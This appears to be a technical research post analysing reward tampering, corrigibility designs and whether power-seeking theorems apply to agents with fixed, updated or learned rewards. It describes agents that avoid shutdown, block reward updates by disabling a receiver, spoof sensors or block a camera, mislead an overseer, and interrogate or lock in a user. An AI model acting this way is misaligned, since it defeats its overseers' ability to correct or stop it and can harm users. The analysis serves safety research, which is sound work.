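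A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its future actions by its present reward function. When it considers a route past the user, it assumes it will still gather rocks afterwards, so it expects to lose nothing by passing the user. It walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. The idea comes from earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

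This agent is indifferent to correction, so it doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. This example is an inference from the agent's design and isn't in the paper.

Which agent is better depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The learning algorithm may also determine which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent later takes, are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

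### Three assumptions about the reward function

The claims about current-reward agents depend on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams.

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is uninformative about transitions: knowing it doesn't help to predict the next state once the agent knows the present state and action. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may want to modify it because the user's reaction could reveal something useful.
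- The reward function is state-based. The reward for a time step depends on the state at that step, and not on which reward function is in force then. A reward function that paid a bonus for every step on which it remained unchanged would break this assumption and give the agent a direct reason to protect it.

Under all three assumptions, the only goal a TI-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it, in the sense of keeping its later choices optimal by its current reward function. It is therefore indifferent to a change that doubles every reward. Under just the private and state-based assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no goal of influencing its reward function at all. It plans as if it won't see its future reward functions, so it doesn't expect to learn from them.

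Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. The privacy assumption looks especially doubtful for a commercial system, since developers inspect their systems and decide what to do with them partly based on what they find.

### Putting current-reward agents into practice

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a version of current-reward optimisation for agents that learn with neural networks. The agent learns from a stream of experiences, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a reward differs enough from what the agent expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies by what the agent has learned to value so far, and discards the experience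 if the copy trained on it scores lower.

One of the seven tasks was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the agent with the check performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were similar on the other tasks, with ten runs of each.

The method needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in copies of the environment without the exploit. In a test on another grid world, the check gave no protection without this initial training. They also removed the check and froze the reward model that the agent had learned from the clean data. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so good initial data may have been enough in most of them.

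The check controls which experiences the agent learns from. But an agent that starts with the wrong values may reject experiences that would correct them, a weakness much like that of the TI-considering agent. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) presents a method intended to produce an agent that accepts correction. The method starts from almost any goal and lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to block them in other ways. It then replaces the original goal with one that scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises this score one action at a time, with a discount rate of 0.

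Hudson's example is a grid world in which the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight to the target and refusing shutdown, and worst by going straight there and accepting it. Under the new goal, going straight there and accepting is best, because it gets the score for going straight there and refusing, plus the bonus.

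The method produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds. A version that Hudson applied through prompts also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. But the new goal doesn't discourage an agent from blocking an update in advance if it loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

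Similar problems arise when the changing reward function is a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob's current opinion sets the reward, showing him conspiracy material gives a reward of −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step, so the system gains by converting him if it runs for more than two steps. Using Bob's initial preferences to set the reward at every step prevents this if he starts out disliking the material. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight objectives, and each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

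### Learning a reward that actions cannot change

A current-reward agent's reward function could change. In Everitt and colleagues' other approach, the reward depends on something the agent learns about but can't affect.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it never observes. It treats what the user says and does as evidence about that function. No action can change what the user intended, so the agent can't tamper with its reward function. It might still want to influence the evidence, but the evidence affects reward only through the agent's own later actions. Under versions of the same three assumptions, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

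In the grid world, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of information, the agent would not learn from it.

This design depends heavily on how the agent interprets evidence. The agent can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward function, because it never observes that function. The designer has to specify the relation, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Seeking better evidence can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

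The counterfactual design avoids specifying that relation. The agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function someone would have written if we had never turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

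In the grid world, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that, under that policy, the user would have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. But it might ignore a real correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the safe policy.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define what it means for learning to be beyond the agent's influence. In their model, a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent has a complete history of its actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only because of what it reveals about the environment:

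P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Here μ ranges over the possible environments. Each environment determines the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's actions only help it learn which environment it is in.

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Everitt and colleagues' description of "uninfluenceable" is closer to unriggability, the weaker condition, but Armstrong and colleagues confirm that direct learning and the counterfactual design are uninfluenceable.

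The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. A banker's reward function gives 10 and a doctor's gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". The expected reward function is therefore the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the outcome, so the process is influenceable.

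If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child in effect chooses the reward function. Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions:

| Action | Value to a banker | Value to a doctor | Reward function learned | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

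Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the reward function that gives more reward. An agent that learns this way can knowingly choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might end up with.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy do it.

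Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to make the swap, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning.

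Armstrong and colleagues also compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid world based on the career example. Each step cost 0.1, and they took the mother's answer as correct. The table gives the average reward of each learner's best policy, judged by that answer:

| What the parents would say | Learning process | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
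| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner asked neither. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it pursued the banker's money.

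These results favour uninfluenceable learning, but designers who want it have to get a great deal right in advance because, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function. The user could then step in if the learning went wrong.

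### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the grid world in which the agent and the reward function see only four nearby squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view by visiting certain tiles. A standard agent covers the whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

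An agent that relies on the same camera as its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the camera to navigate. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can block that camera without losing any of its own information.

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, the reward function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which puts the diamond in the goal area. This works whenever some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task, but anyone who could write such a reward function could usually program the behaviour directly. Such a reward function also depends on histories rather than states, unlike those in the power-seeking theorems.

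The other remedy, which Hibbard proposed, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can predict what it would see without the picture, so it doesn't believe there is a diamond. For this to work, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes show whether the task is going well.

The agent could also tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. As with reward functions, a TI-considering agent may want to preserve its model, and a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it.

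An experiment by Opryshko and colleagues gives this idea some support. In one of their tasks, an agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their check stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave the agent a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn such a model itself.

Another approach is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) train an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of its current action. In their test, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed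 in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, for instance by misleading the overseer about what its action will achieve. In a separate test with loan applications, multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on the action's actual consequences.

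### The paths that stay open

Everitt and colleagues claim only to prevent reward tampering. They leave instrumental goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, along with side effects.

Their designs deal with the paths that run through the reward function, its inputs and the learning process. They must leave open the path from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its reward, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to pick up a diamond. But the state of the world also includes the off switch, the power supply and the people who might use them. The diagrams therefore can't rule out that the agent has a goal of controlling these things. They can't confirm it either, because they can never establish that an agent has a particular goal.

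## Do the theorems hold for an agent whose reward is fixed?

Yes. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents whose reward function never changes. Their model contains no action that alters a reward function, so none of their proofs relies on tampering. Preventing an agent from tampering therefore violates none of the theorems' assumptions.

This answer covers an agent whose reward function is fixed and depends on the true state of the world. Reward functions that are learned or updated, or that rely on sensors the agent can fool, need separate arguments.

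### The two models side by side

Turner and colleagues start with an MDP without rewards and then add a list of rewards r. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the reward function instead depends on a parameter Θₜ, which can change at each time step t.

| | Turner and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at step t | R(Sₜ) | R(Sₜ; Θₜ) |
| Next state depends on | Present state and action | Present state and action |
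| Next reward function | Same as the present one | Depends on the present one, the intended one, the state and the action |
| What the agent maximises | Discounted sum or long-run average | Undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps |

Turner and colleagues' model has no counterpart to the changing parameter Θₜ. If Θₜ keeps the same value Θ throughout, the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes R(Sₜ; Θ), which depends only on the state. Listing its value for every state gives r. The two models are then the same except for the time horizon.

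The formula V = f · r also depends on the reward staying constant, because it multiplies all the discounted time an agent spends in a state by a single reward, whether that time comes early or late. If a clean rug earned the vacuum cleaner a reward of 4 today and 10 tomorrow, no single number in r could give the right value.

Everitt and colleagues come close to making this comparison when they remark that a standard MDP isn't enough to determine whether an agent tampers with its reward function. In their grid world, two floor tiles hold the reward function only because the designers say so, and the designers also have to specify which ways of changing it are legitimate. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions, so they don't depend on anyone being unsure what the agent's reward is. The claim that the theorems cover agents with a fixed reward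 is an inference from these two sets of definitions.

We could still fit the changing parameter into an ordinary MDP by making it part of the state. Each state of the grid world would then record the settings of the two tiles as well as the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and the reward would be a fixed function of this larger state. But the theorems' count of reward functions would then include every way of assigning rewards to the larger states, and many of these reward diamonds whatever the tiles show. Under those reward functions, stepping on a tile doesn't change whether diamonds are rewarded, so it isn't tampering.

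The theorems also assume that the transitions don't depend on the reward function. The swap argument gives the agent different rewards and relies on its options staying the same. Suppose engineers read each robot's reward function before starting it, and remove the wheels from any robot that would do better by avoiding shutdown. Every robot has a fixed reward function, but they all end up off. The theorems don't apply here, because swapping the rewards also changes what the robot can do.

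This requirement resembles Everitt and colleagues' privacy assumption, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their assumption concerns a single agent while it is running, whereas the theorems require the environment to be the same for all the reward functions they compare.

### The switch example

A small environment shows how the theorems work for an agent with a fixed reward. From the start state, the agent can enter a permanent off state or move to a hub. From the hub, it moves to one of k end states and stays there forever. Nothing is random, and no action affects the reward function.

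The figures for this example, here and below, are calculations from Turner and colleagues' definitions and not published results.

Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. It visits the start and the hub only once each, so their rewards don't affect the average. The agent should therefore go to whichever of the remaining k + 1 states has the highest reward, which means shutting down if that is the off state.

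If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of these states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Therefore

P(off is optimal) = 1/(k + 1)

This is 1/3 with two end states and 1/10 with nine. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter because the calculation uses only the order of the rewards.

The same fraction holds within a single orbit, without any assumption about probabilities. With two end states, the environment has five states. Suppose their rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, which gives an orbit of 120 reward functions. There are 20 ways to assign rewards to the start and the hub, and then six ways to assign the other three. The off state gets the largest of those three in two of the six, so it is optimal for 40 of the 120 reward functions, or one third. Any other five distinct numbers give the same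 result, and the same argument gives 1/(k + 1) for k end states.

When the rewards are distinct, avoiding off is therefore optimal for exactly k out of every k + 1 reward functions, which is the minimum that Turner and Tadepalli's corollary guarantees.

Repeated reward values produce ties. For example, the reward function that gives 1 to the off state and 0 to the other four has an orbit of five members, one for each place the 1 could go. Shutdown is strictly best in one of them, and an end state is strictly best in two. In the other two, the 1 falls on the start or the hub, where the agent can't stay, so all its destinations are equally good. Avoiding shutdown is therefore still best in two of the three cases without such a tie.

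With only one end state, the reward functions without ties split evenly between shutdown and the alternative, as in Saklakov's model. The stronger conclusion of Corollary 6.14 therefore applies only when there are two or more end states.

These results depend on the agent maximising average reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the theorems to criticise them, and concludes that in the eight-state environment most reward functions favour going left over shutting down at any discount rate. A counterexample shows that this is too strong. Suppose one state has a reward of 0, every other state has a reward of 1, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. If the 0 is at the left gate or at L1, shutting down is better, because going left means visiting both. Going left is better only if the 0 is at the off state. Shutting down is therefore better for two placements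 of the 0, and going left for one. If the agent maximises average reward instead, the gate's reward no longer matters, and each option is better for one placement.

The fraction 1/3 also isn't the probability that a particular agent will shut itself down. If off is worth 9 and the two end states are worth 4 and 6, an optimal agent that maximises average reward always shuts down. Thorstad similarly objects that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them.

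That is true of an agent with a fixed reward, but it doesn't make a fixed reward safe. Preventing tampering doesn't determine which reward function the agent has, although it keeps that function from changing. If the designers fix a function that gives the highest reward to an end state other than the off state, the agent's best policy is to avoid the off state, and it remains the best policy because the function can't change.

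### What happens when a barrier blocks tampering?

In the theorems' terms, a physical barrier that keeps the reward function fixed also removes some of the states the agent can reach. If the reward program runs on a computer in a locked room, for example, the lock keeps the robot from tampering with the program and from doing anything else in that room.

Removing states in this way can lower the agent's POWER but can't raise it. Every plan that remains was already available before, so the best remaining plan can't be better than the old one under any reward function. POWER averages over these best plans, so it can't rise either. (This assumes that the barrier only takes options away and doesn't, for example, come with a new power supply.)

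In the switch example, suppose there are nine end states and seven of them are in the locked room. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the hub's POWER is the average value of the largest of k random rewards, where k is the number of end states the agent can reach from the hub. This average is k/(k + 1). The POWER of the off state is always 1/2.

| End states the agent can reach | POWER at the hub | Share of reward functions for which off is optimal |
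|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 |

Locking the room lowers the hub's POWER from 0.90 to 0.67 and makes shutdown optimal more than three times as often, so the barrier does reduce the tendency to avoid shutdown. But staying on is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though the agent can no longer reach its reward program.

The strict form of Corollary 6.14 holds if the agent can still reach at least two 1-cycles besides the off state. A robot that can park permanently in either the kitchen or the hall meets this condition. A barrier would make the condition fail only if it left the agent at most one place to stay permanently, which is a very tight restriction if the purpose is only to protect a computer.

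A barrier can also change where an agent goes to seek power. Suppose a robot can shut down, go through a left door to two end states, or go through a right door to nine. If the robot maximises average reward and the rewards are independent draws as before, the best destination is on the right with probability 9/12, on the left with probability 2/12 and off with probability 1/12. Now suppose a lock blocks eight of the nine states on the right. The probabilities become 1/4 for the right, 1/2 for the left and 1/4 for off. The robot now tends to favour the left door over the right, but it still tends to avoid shutdown.

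An action that leads to a state with lower POWER can still be more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, assuming uniform rewards and γ = 1. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. Working out how a barrier affects shutdown therefore requires calculating how often shutdown is optimal, as in the table, and not just POWER.

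### A fixed reward function with unreliable inputs

In the theorems, reward depends on the true state of the world, but a real reward program calculates it from sensor readings, which an agent may be able to manipulate.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so the car stops driving. Its reward function hasn't changed, and still gives reward when the receiver reports that the car is at its destination. But the car earned no reward for being in its garage before it used the bug and earns full reward for being there afterwards, so a list with one reward for each location can't describe its rewards.

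We can try to repair the model by including the receiver's condition in the state. The garage with an accurate receiver and the garage with a fooled one then count as two states, each with its own fixed reward. This gives us a list r again, but we still can't learn much about the car from the theorems.

The theorems count reward functions the car couldn't have. A program that reads only the GPS must give the same reward to the destination and to the garage with a fooled receiver, because the GPS reading is the same in both. If an orbit's reward values are all distinct, every member gives those two states different rewards. So knowing what at least half of an orbit favours doesn't tell us what GPS-based reward functions favour.

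The switch example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are nine end states, and the reward program's sensor gives one reading in all of them and another in the off state. All nine must then have the same reward. If the rewards for the two readings are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the off state is optimal with probability 1/2 instead of 1/10. Corollary 6.14 still holds because it counts over the whole orbit, and the reward functions that give all nine end states the same reward are a special case within that orbit.

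The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state. If the car navigates with the receiver it has spoofed, it may not know where it is. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a different model for this kind of tampering, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has full access to the underlying state. The theorems don't cover such models.

Another fix is to treat the sensor readings as the states. Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* gives this approach some support while answering another objection. Critics had argued that the theorems depend on how someone chooses to divide the world into states. If Pac-Man's death were really an enormous number of different states that look similar to us, for example, dying would offer more options than surviving.

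If the off state in the switch example came in m versions that could each have their own reward, one of them would be optimal with probability m/(m + k). With k = 9 end states and m = 91 versions of off, this probability is 91%.

Turner replies that the agent's inputs and outputs, together with the task, determine what the states are. If the agent's inputs are Pac-Man screens, the number of game-over states depends on how many different game-over screens there are, which is a question of fact. This seems a good answer to the objection, but the same rule has to apply to the other destinations. If nine end states produce the same input, they should also count as one.

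The reply also requires that what the agent sees next depend only on what it sees now and the action it takes. Fooled sensors can easily violate this condition. In the version of the grid world where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, a fake diamond looks the same as a real one but stays in view when the agent walks away. Two identical views, followed by the same step, can therefore lead to different views. The sensor readings then don't form an MDP, so the theorems don't apply to them.

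The theorems therefore don't cover an agent that has a protected reward program but can fool its camera, although such an agent might still seek power. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, would make the theorems apply if the agent always knew the true state and the reward function read its beliefs correctly.

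## Does the answer change when the reward is learned or updated?

The answer changes for some designs. The swap argument behind the theorems requires an agent that chooses the best available future according to a single reward function, and the agent's options must stay the same when the rewards are swapped. An agent that accepts updates may judge its later choices by a different function from its earlier ones. An agent that learns its reward has to start acting before it knows its reward function. If people respond to what the agent does, their responses may depend on the rewards being swapped, so the agent's options may change too.

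The figures below are calculations from the published definitions unless the text names a source for them.

### An agent that ignores future updates

A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if its present reward function were permanent, so results about single actions for agents with a fixed reward also apply to it. For example, Proposition 6.9 can show that, among reward functions that make at least one of two actions optimal, most make a particular one optimal. The same is true of the reward functions this agent might have now. Entering the off state is also a single action. In the switch example, an agent that maximises average reward enters it only if off has the highest reward under its present function. If the states' rewards are drawn independently, this happens with probability 1/(k + 1), as it does for a fixed reward.

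Results about an agent's final destination hold only while its reward function stays fixed. Suppose an agent can enter the state off, worth 5, or move to a hub that leads to two end states, A and B, worth 9 and 2. It moves to the hub, on its way to A. Its operators then install a new function that gives 5 to off, 1 to A and 3 to B. The agent can't reach off from the hub, so it goes to B. B was the worst destination under the old function and isn't the best under the new one, so a theorem about optimal destinations doesn't predict where this agent ends up.

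Frequent updates can even reverse the long-run result. In a modified version of the example, the agent can leave any of nine end states but can't leave the tenth, off, which is always one step away. Operators replace the reward function at random from time to time, leaving the agent long enough to reach the state that the new function rewards most. Most reward functions favour staying on at every moment, but the agent almost certainly ends up off because it only has to draw one that doesn't. Each function favours staying on with probability 9/10, so the chance that the agent is still running after ten functions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and after fifty it is about 0.5%.

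Real operators don't draw reward functions at random. To turn the agent off, they need only one update that makes being off the best state, provided the agent can still reach that state. Under this design, the agent has no reason to resist the update.

### Is shutdown an update or a state?

The last point depends on how the off switch works. Suppose a robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns a reward of 1 per step in one room and nothing elsewhere, including when it is off. The direct route to the room takes one step and passes an operator who switches off half the robots that come by. A detour takes two steps and avoids her.

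If she stops robots by cutting their power, the robot's model of the world includes a 50% chance of entering the off state. The direct route is worth half of 0.9/(1 − 0.9), which is 4.5, and the detour is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.9), which is 8.1, so the robot takes the detour.

If she stops them by installing a function that rewards only being off, the robot does not account for the change when it plans. It values the direct route at the full 9 and walks past her. Half of the time, it receives the update and then shuts itself down.

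An operator might update a robot's reward function or cut its power for the same purpose, but the robot may respond differently. An agent that ignores possible updates when it plans is indifferent to changes in its reward function, but a power cut changes the state of the world, which the agent still plans around. In their work on safe interruption, Orseau and Armstrong model the off switch as forcing a change in the agent's policy, which is close to a reward update. A designer can arrange this for a switch that works through software, but doing so is harder for a plug in the wall, so a robot that accepts every update might still guard its plug.

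### An agent that plans for updates

A TI-considering agent foresees that it will act on whatever reward function it has later, but it judges the results by its current one. Having many options is therefore much less useful to it if its later self will choose among them using a different reward function than if its reward function will stay the same.

Take the switch example with two end states, and suppose that operators will certainly replace the agent's reward function at the hub with an independent random one. From the agent's present point of view, each end state is equally likely, so the hub is worth the average of the two. Let the rewards be 0, 5 and 6 in some order:

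| Off | The two end states | Hub, fixed reward | Hub, reward replaced | Better with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 and 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Off |
| 5 | 0 and 6 | 6 | 3 | Off |
| 0 | 5 and 6 | 6 | 5.5 | Hub |

Off is best in one case out of three with a fixed reward but in two out of three with the replacement, so the conclusion of Corollary 6.14 fails in this orbit. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 6, the hub is best in two cases out of three, so the result now depends on the size of the rewards and not only on their order. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, off is best exactly half the time, however many end states there are.

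An agent that expects to lose control of its later choices therefore has no general tendency to avoid shutdown. This assumes that the agent can't stop the update. Suppose it can disable its receiver on the way to the hub without losing any reward. The hub is then worth as much as it was with a fixed reward. Shutdown is best for only 1/(k + 1) of reward functions, and for the rest the agent disables the receiver and stays on.

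The benefit of blocking an update grows with the number of options. Averaged over uniform rewards, with k end states, an agent that keeps its reward function can expect k/(k + 1) per step after the hub, while one that loses it can expect 1/2. The difference is about 0.17 with two end states and 0.4 with nine. Blocking an update is worth most in the environments that most strongly favour staying on. So this agent has the fixed-reward agent's reasons for keeping its options open, and also a reason to make sure that its current reward function determines which option it takes.

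Random replacement is an extreme case. If operators usually make small corrections, the new reward function will rank most choices the same way as the old one, so the agent loses less by accepting it.

### A learner with nothing more to learn

A direct learner never observes the intended reward function, so it works with a probability for each candidate.

The distributions in the power-seeking theorems can describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent that knows its reward function and acts optimally for it, whereas a direct learner is itself unsure of its reward. The learner's uncertainty makes no difference if no more evidence will ever arrive. The value of a policy is V = f · r, and the visit distribution f doesn't depend on the reward, so the average of V over the candidates is f multiplied by the average reward function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues,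 2016) notes the well-known result that an agent in an MDP can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the mean if it can't learn more.

The theorems therefore apply to the mean reward function as they would to any fixed one. But the mean can favour an option that is best under none of the candidates:

| | Off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the user prefers A | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| If the user prefers B | 6 | 0 | 10 |
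| Mean, if both are equally likely | 6 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that knew what the user wanted would never choose off here, but a learner that will find out nothing more chooses it, because its mean reward is 6 and the mean reward of A or B is 5. The theorems still hold for the orbit of this mean reward function, since moving the 6 to A or B makes that end state best.

A learner with no information about its reward is indifferent between all its options if its candidate reward functions treat every state alike, because the mean reward is then the same everywhere. This counts as a tie in the theorems, so they imply nothing about what the agent will do.

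### A learner that will soon know its reward

When the agent can receive more evidence about its reward, the mean reward function no longer fully describes what it maximises. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agent maximising expected reward under any learning process acts as if it had a single reward function defined on complete histories of actions and observations. The theorems count reward functions defined on states, so they don't directly cover this history-based function.

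There is a case, though, in which the POWER formula gives an exact answer. Suppose the agent makes one move and then learns its whole reward function, whatever the move was. After that it acts optimally. When it chooses the move, it doesn't know which function it will have, so it values arriving in a state s at the average of V\*(s, γ) over the candidates. The following derivation turns this into POWER. The definition is

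POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Multiplying both sides by γ/(1 − γ) and adding the mean reward of s gives

E[V\*(s, γ)] = E[R(s)] + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s, γ)

So the agent rates each move by the expected immediate reward plus a multiple of the POWER it will have afterwards, averaged over the states the move could lead to. The multiple is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so a farsighted agent chooses almost entirely by POWER.

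In the switch example with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, every state has a mean reward of 0.5. The off state has POWER 0.5, so moving there is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5. The hub has POWER 2/3 with two end states and 0.9 with nine, so moving there is worth 6.5 or 8.6, and the learner goes to the hub in both cases.

This tendency is stronger than in the fixed-reward case. With two end states, the off state is the best choice under a third of reward functions for an agent that knows its reward and maximises the long-run average. A learner with this prior never chooses off, because it has to decide before it can find out whether its reward function is one of these. For it to choose off, designers would have to make it expect much more reward there. If the reward for being off were known for certain, it would have to exceed 0.65 per step with two end states and 0.86 with nine.

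The candidates in the table about A and B show the same effect. With nothing more to learn, the agent preferred being off to staying on, by 6 to 5. If it will learn the user's preference at the hub, it can then be sure of getting 10 per step, so a farsighted agent stays on.

### The general result

The one-step formula is a special case of a published theorem. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an assistant whose designer reveals the true reward function at some later, possibly random, time. They prove that the assistant's expected value splits into the mean reward it collects while it waits and its discounted POWER at the reveal. If the mean reward is the same in every state, the best plan maximises the POWER part. If the reveal is infinitely far off, only the mean reward matters, as with a learner that has nothing more to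 learn.

They also treat a designer who has a fixed probability p of revealing the function at each step. The assistant should then act as though it were in an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V\*(s, γ)]

and a discount rate of (1 − p)γ. A higher p puts more weight on keeping options open and less on collecting reward in the meantime.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli present this behaviour as desirable, giving the example of a driver without a passenger who waits where many likely customers are within easy reach. They also use the model to explain why an agent should avoid irreversible side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner. In two small grid worlds, they compared an ordinary agent with one that was penalised for changing its ability to pursue twenty random goals, and scored both as if someone had corrected them at step 10. In the grid with the crate,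 the penalised agent did better for 78% of 1,000 randomly drawn true reward functions. In a grid with a person walking back and forth, it did better for only 49%, and they are unsure why the results differ.

So POWER can be high because a crate is intact or because an off switch is disabled, and the value alone doesn't show which. The paper warns that an agent sharing its environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, or may wander too far away for them to reach it easily. The theorem excludes the first danger by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the reveal happens.

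### Getting the answer early

If the agent can affect when it learns, information becomes worth pursuing. If the learning process is unriggable, the agent can't expect to shift the reward function in its favour, so it gains from learning only because it can choose differently once it knows more.

At the hub with nine end states and uniform rewards, an informed agent can expect 0.9 per step and an uninformed one 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the discounted difference adds up to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3.6 in one-off reward to learn the rewards before it has to choose, even though no state can give it more than 1 in a single step. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 39.6. Learning the rewards is worth more when the agent has more options or a longer horizon.

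This quantifies Everitt and colleagues' worry that a direct learner might forcefully interrogate its user. The user presumably hates being interrogated, so the intended reward function already penalizes it. That protects the user if the agent's candidate reward functions reflect how much the user minds. But if they assign interrogation a penalty of 2 when the answer is worth 3.6, the agent interrogates.

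An agent that wants information has another reason to keep running, since it can't use an answer that arrives after it has shut down. It also has a reason to keep the user available, which it could do harmlessly, by reminding her to reply, or harmfully, by locking her in.

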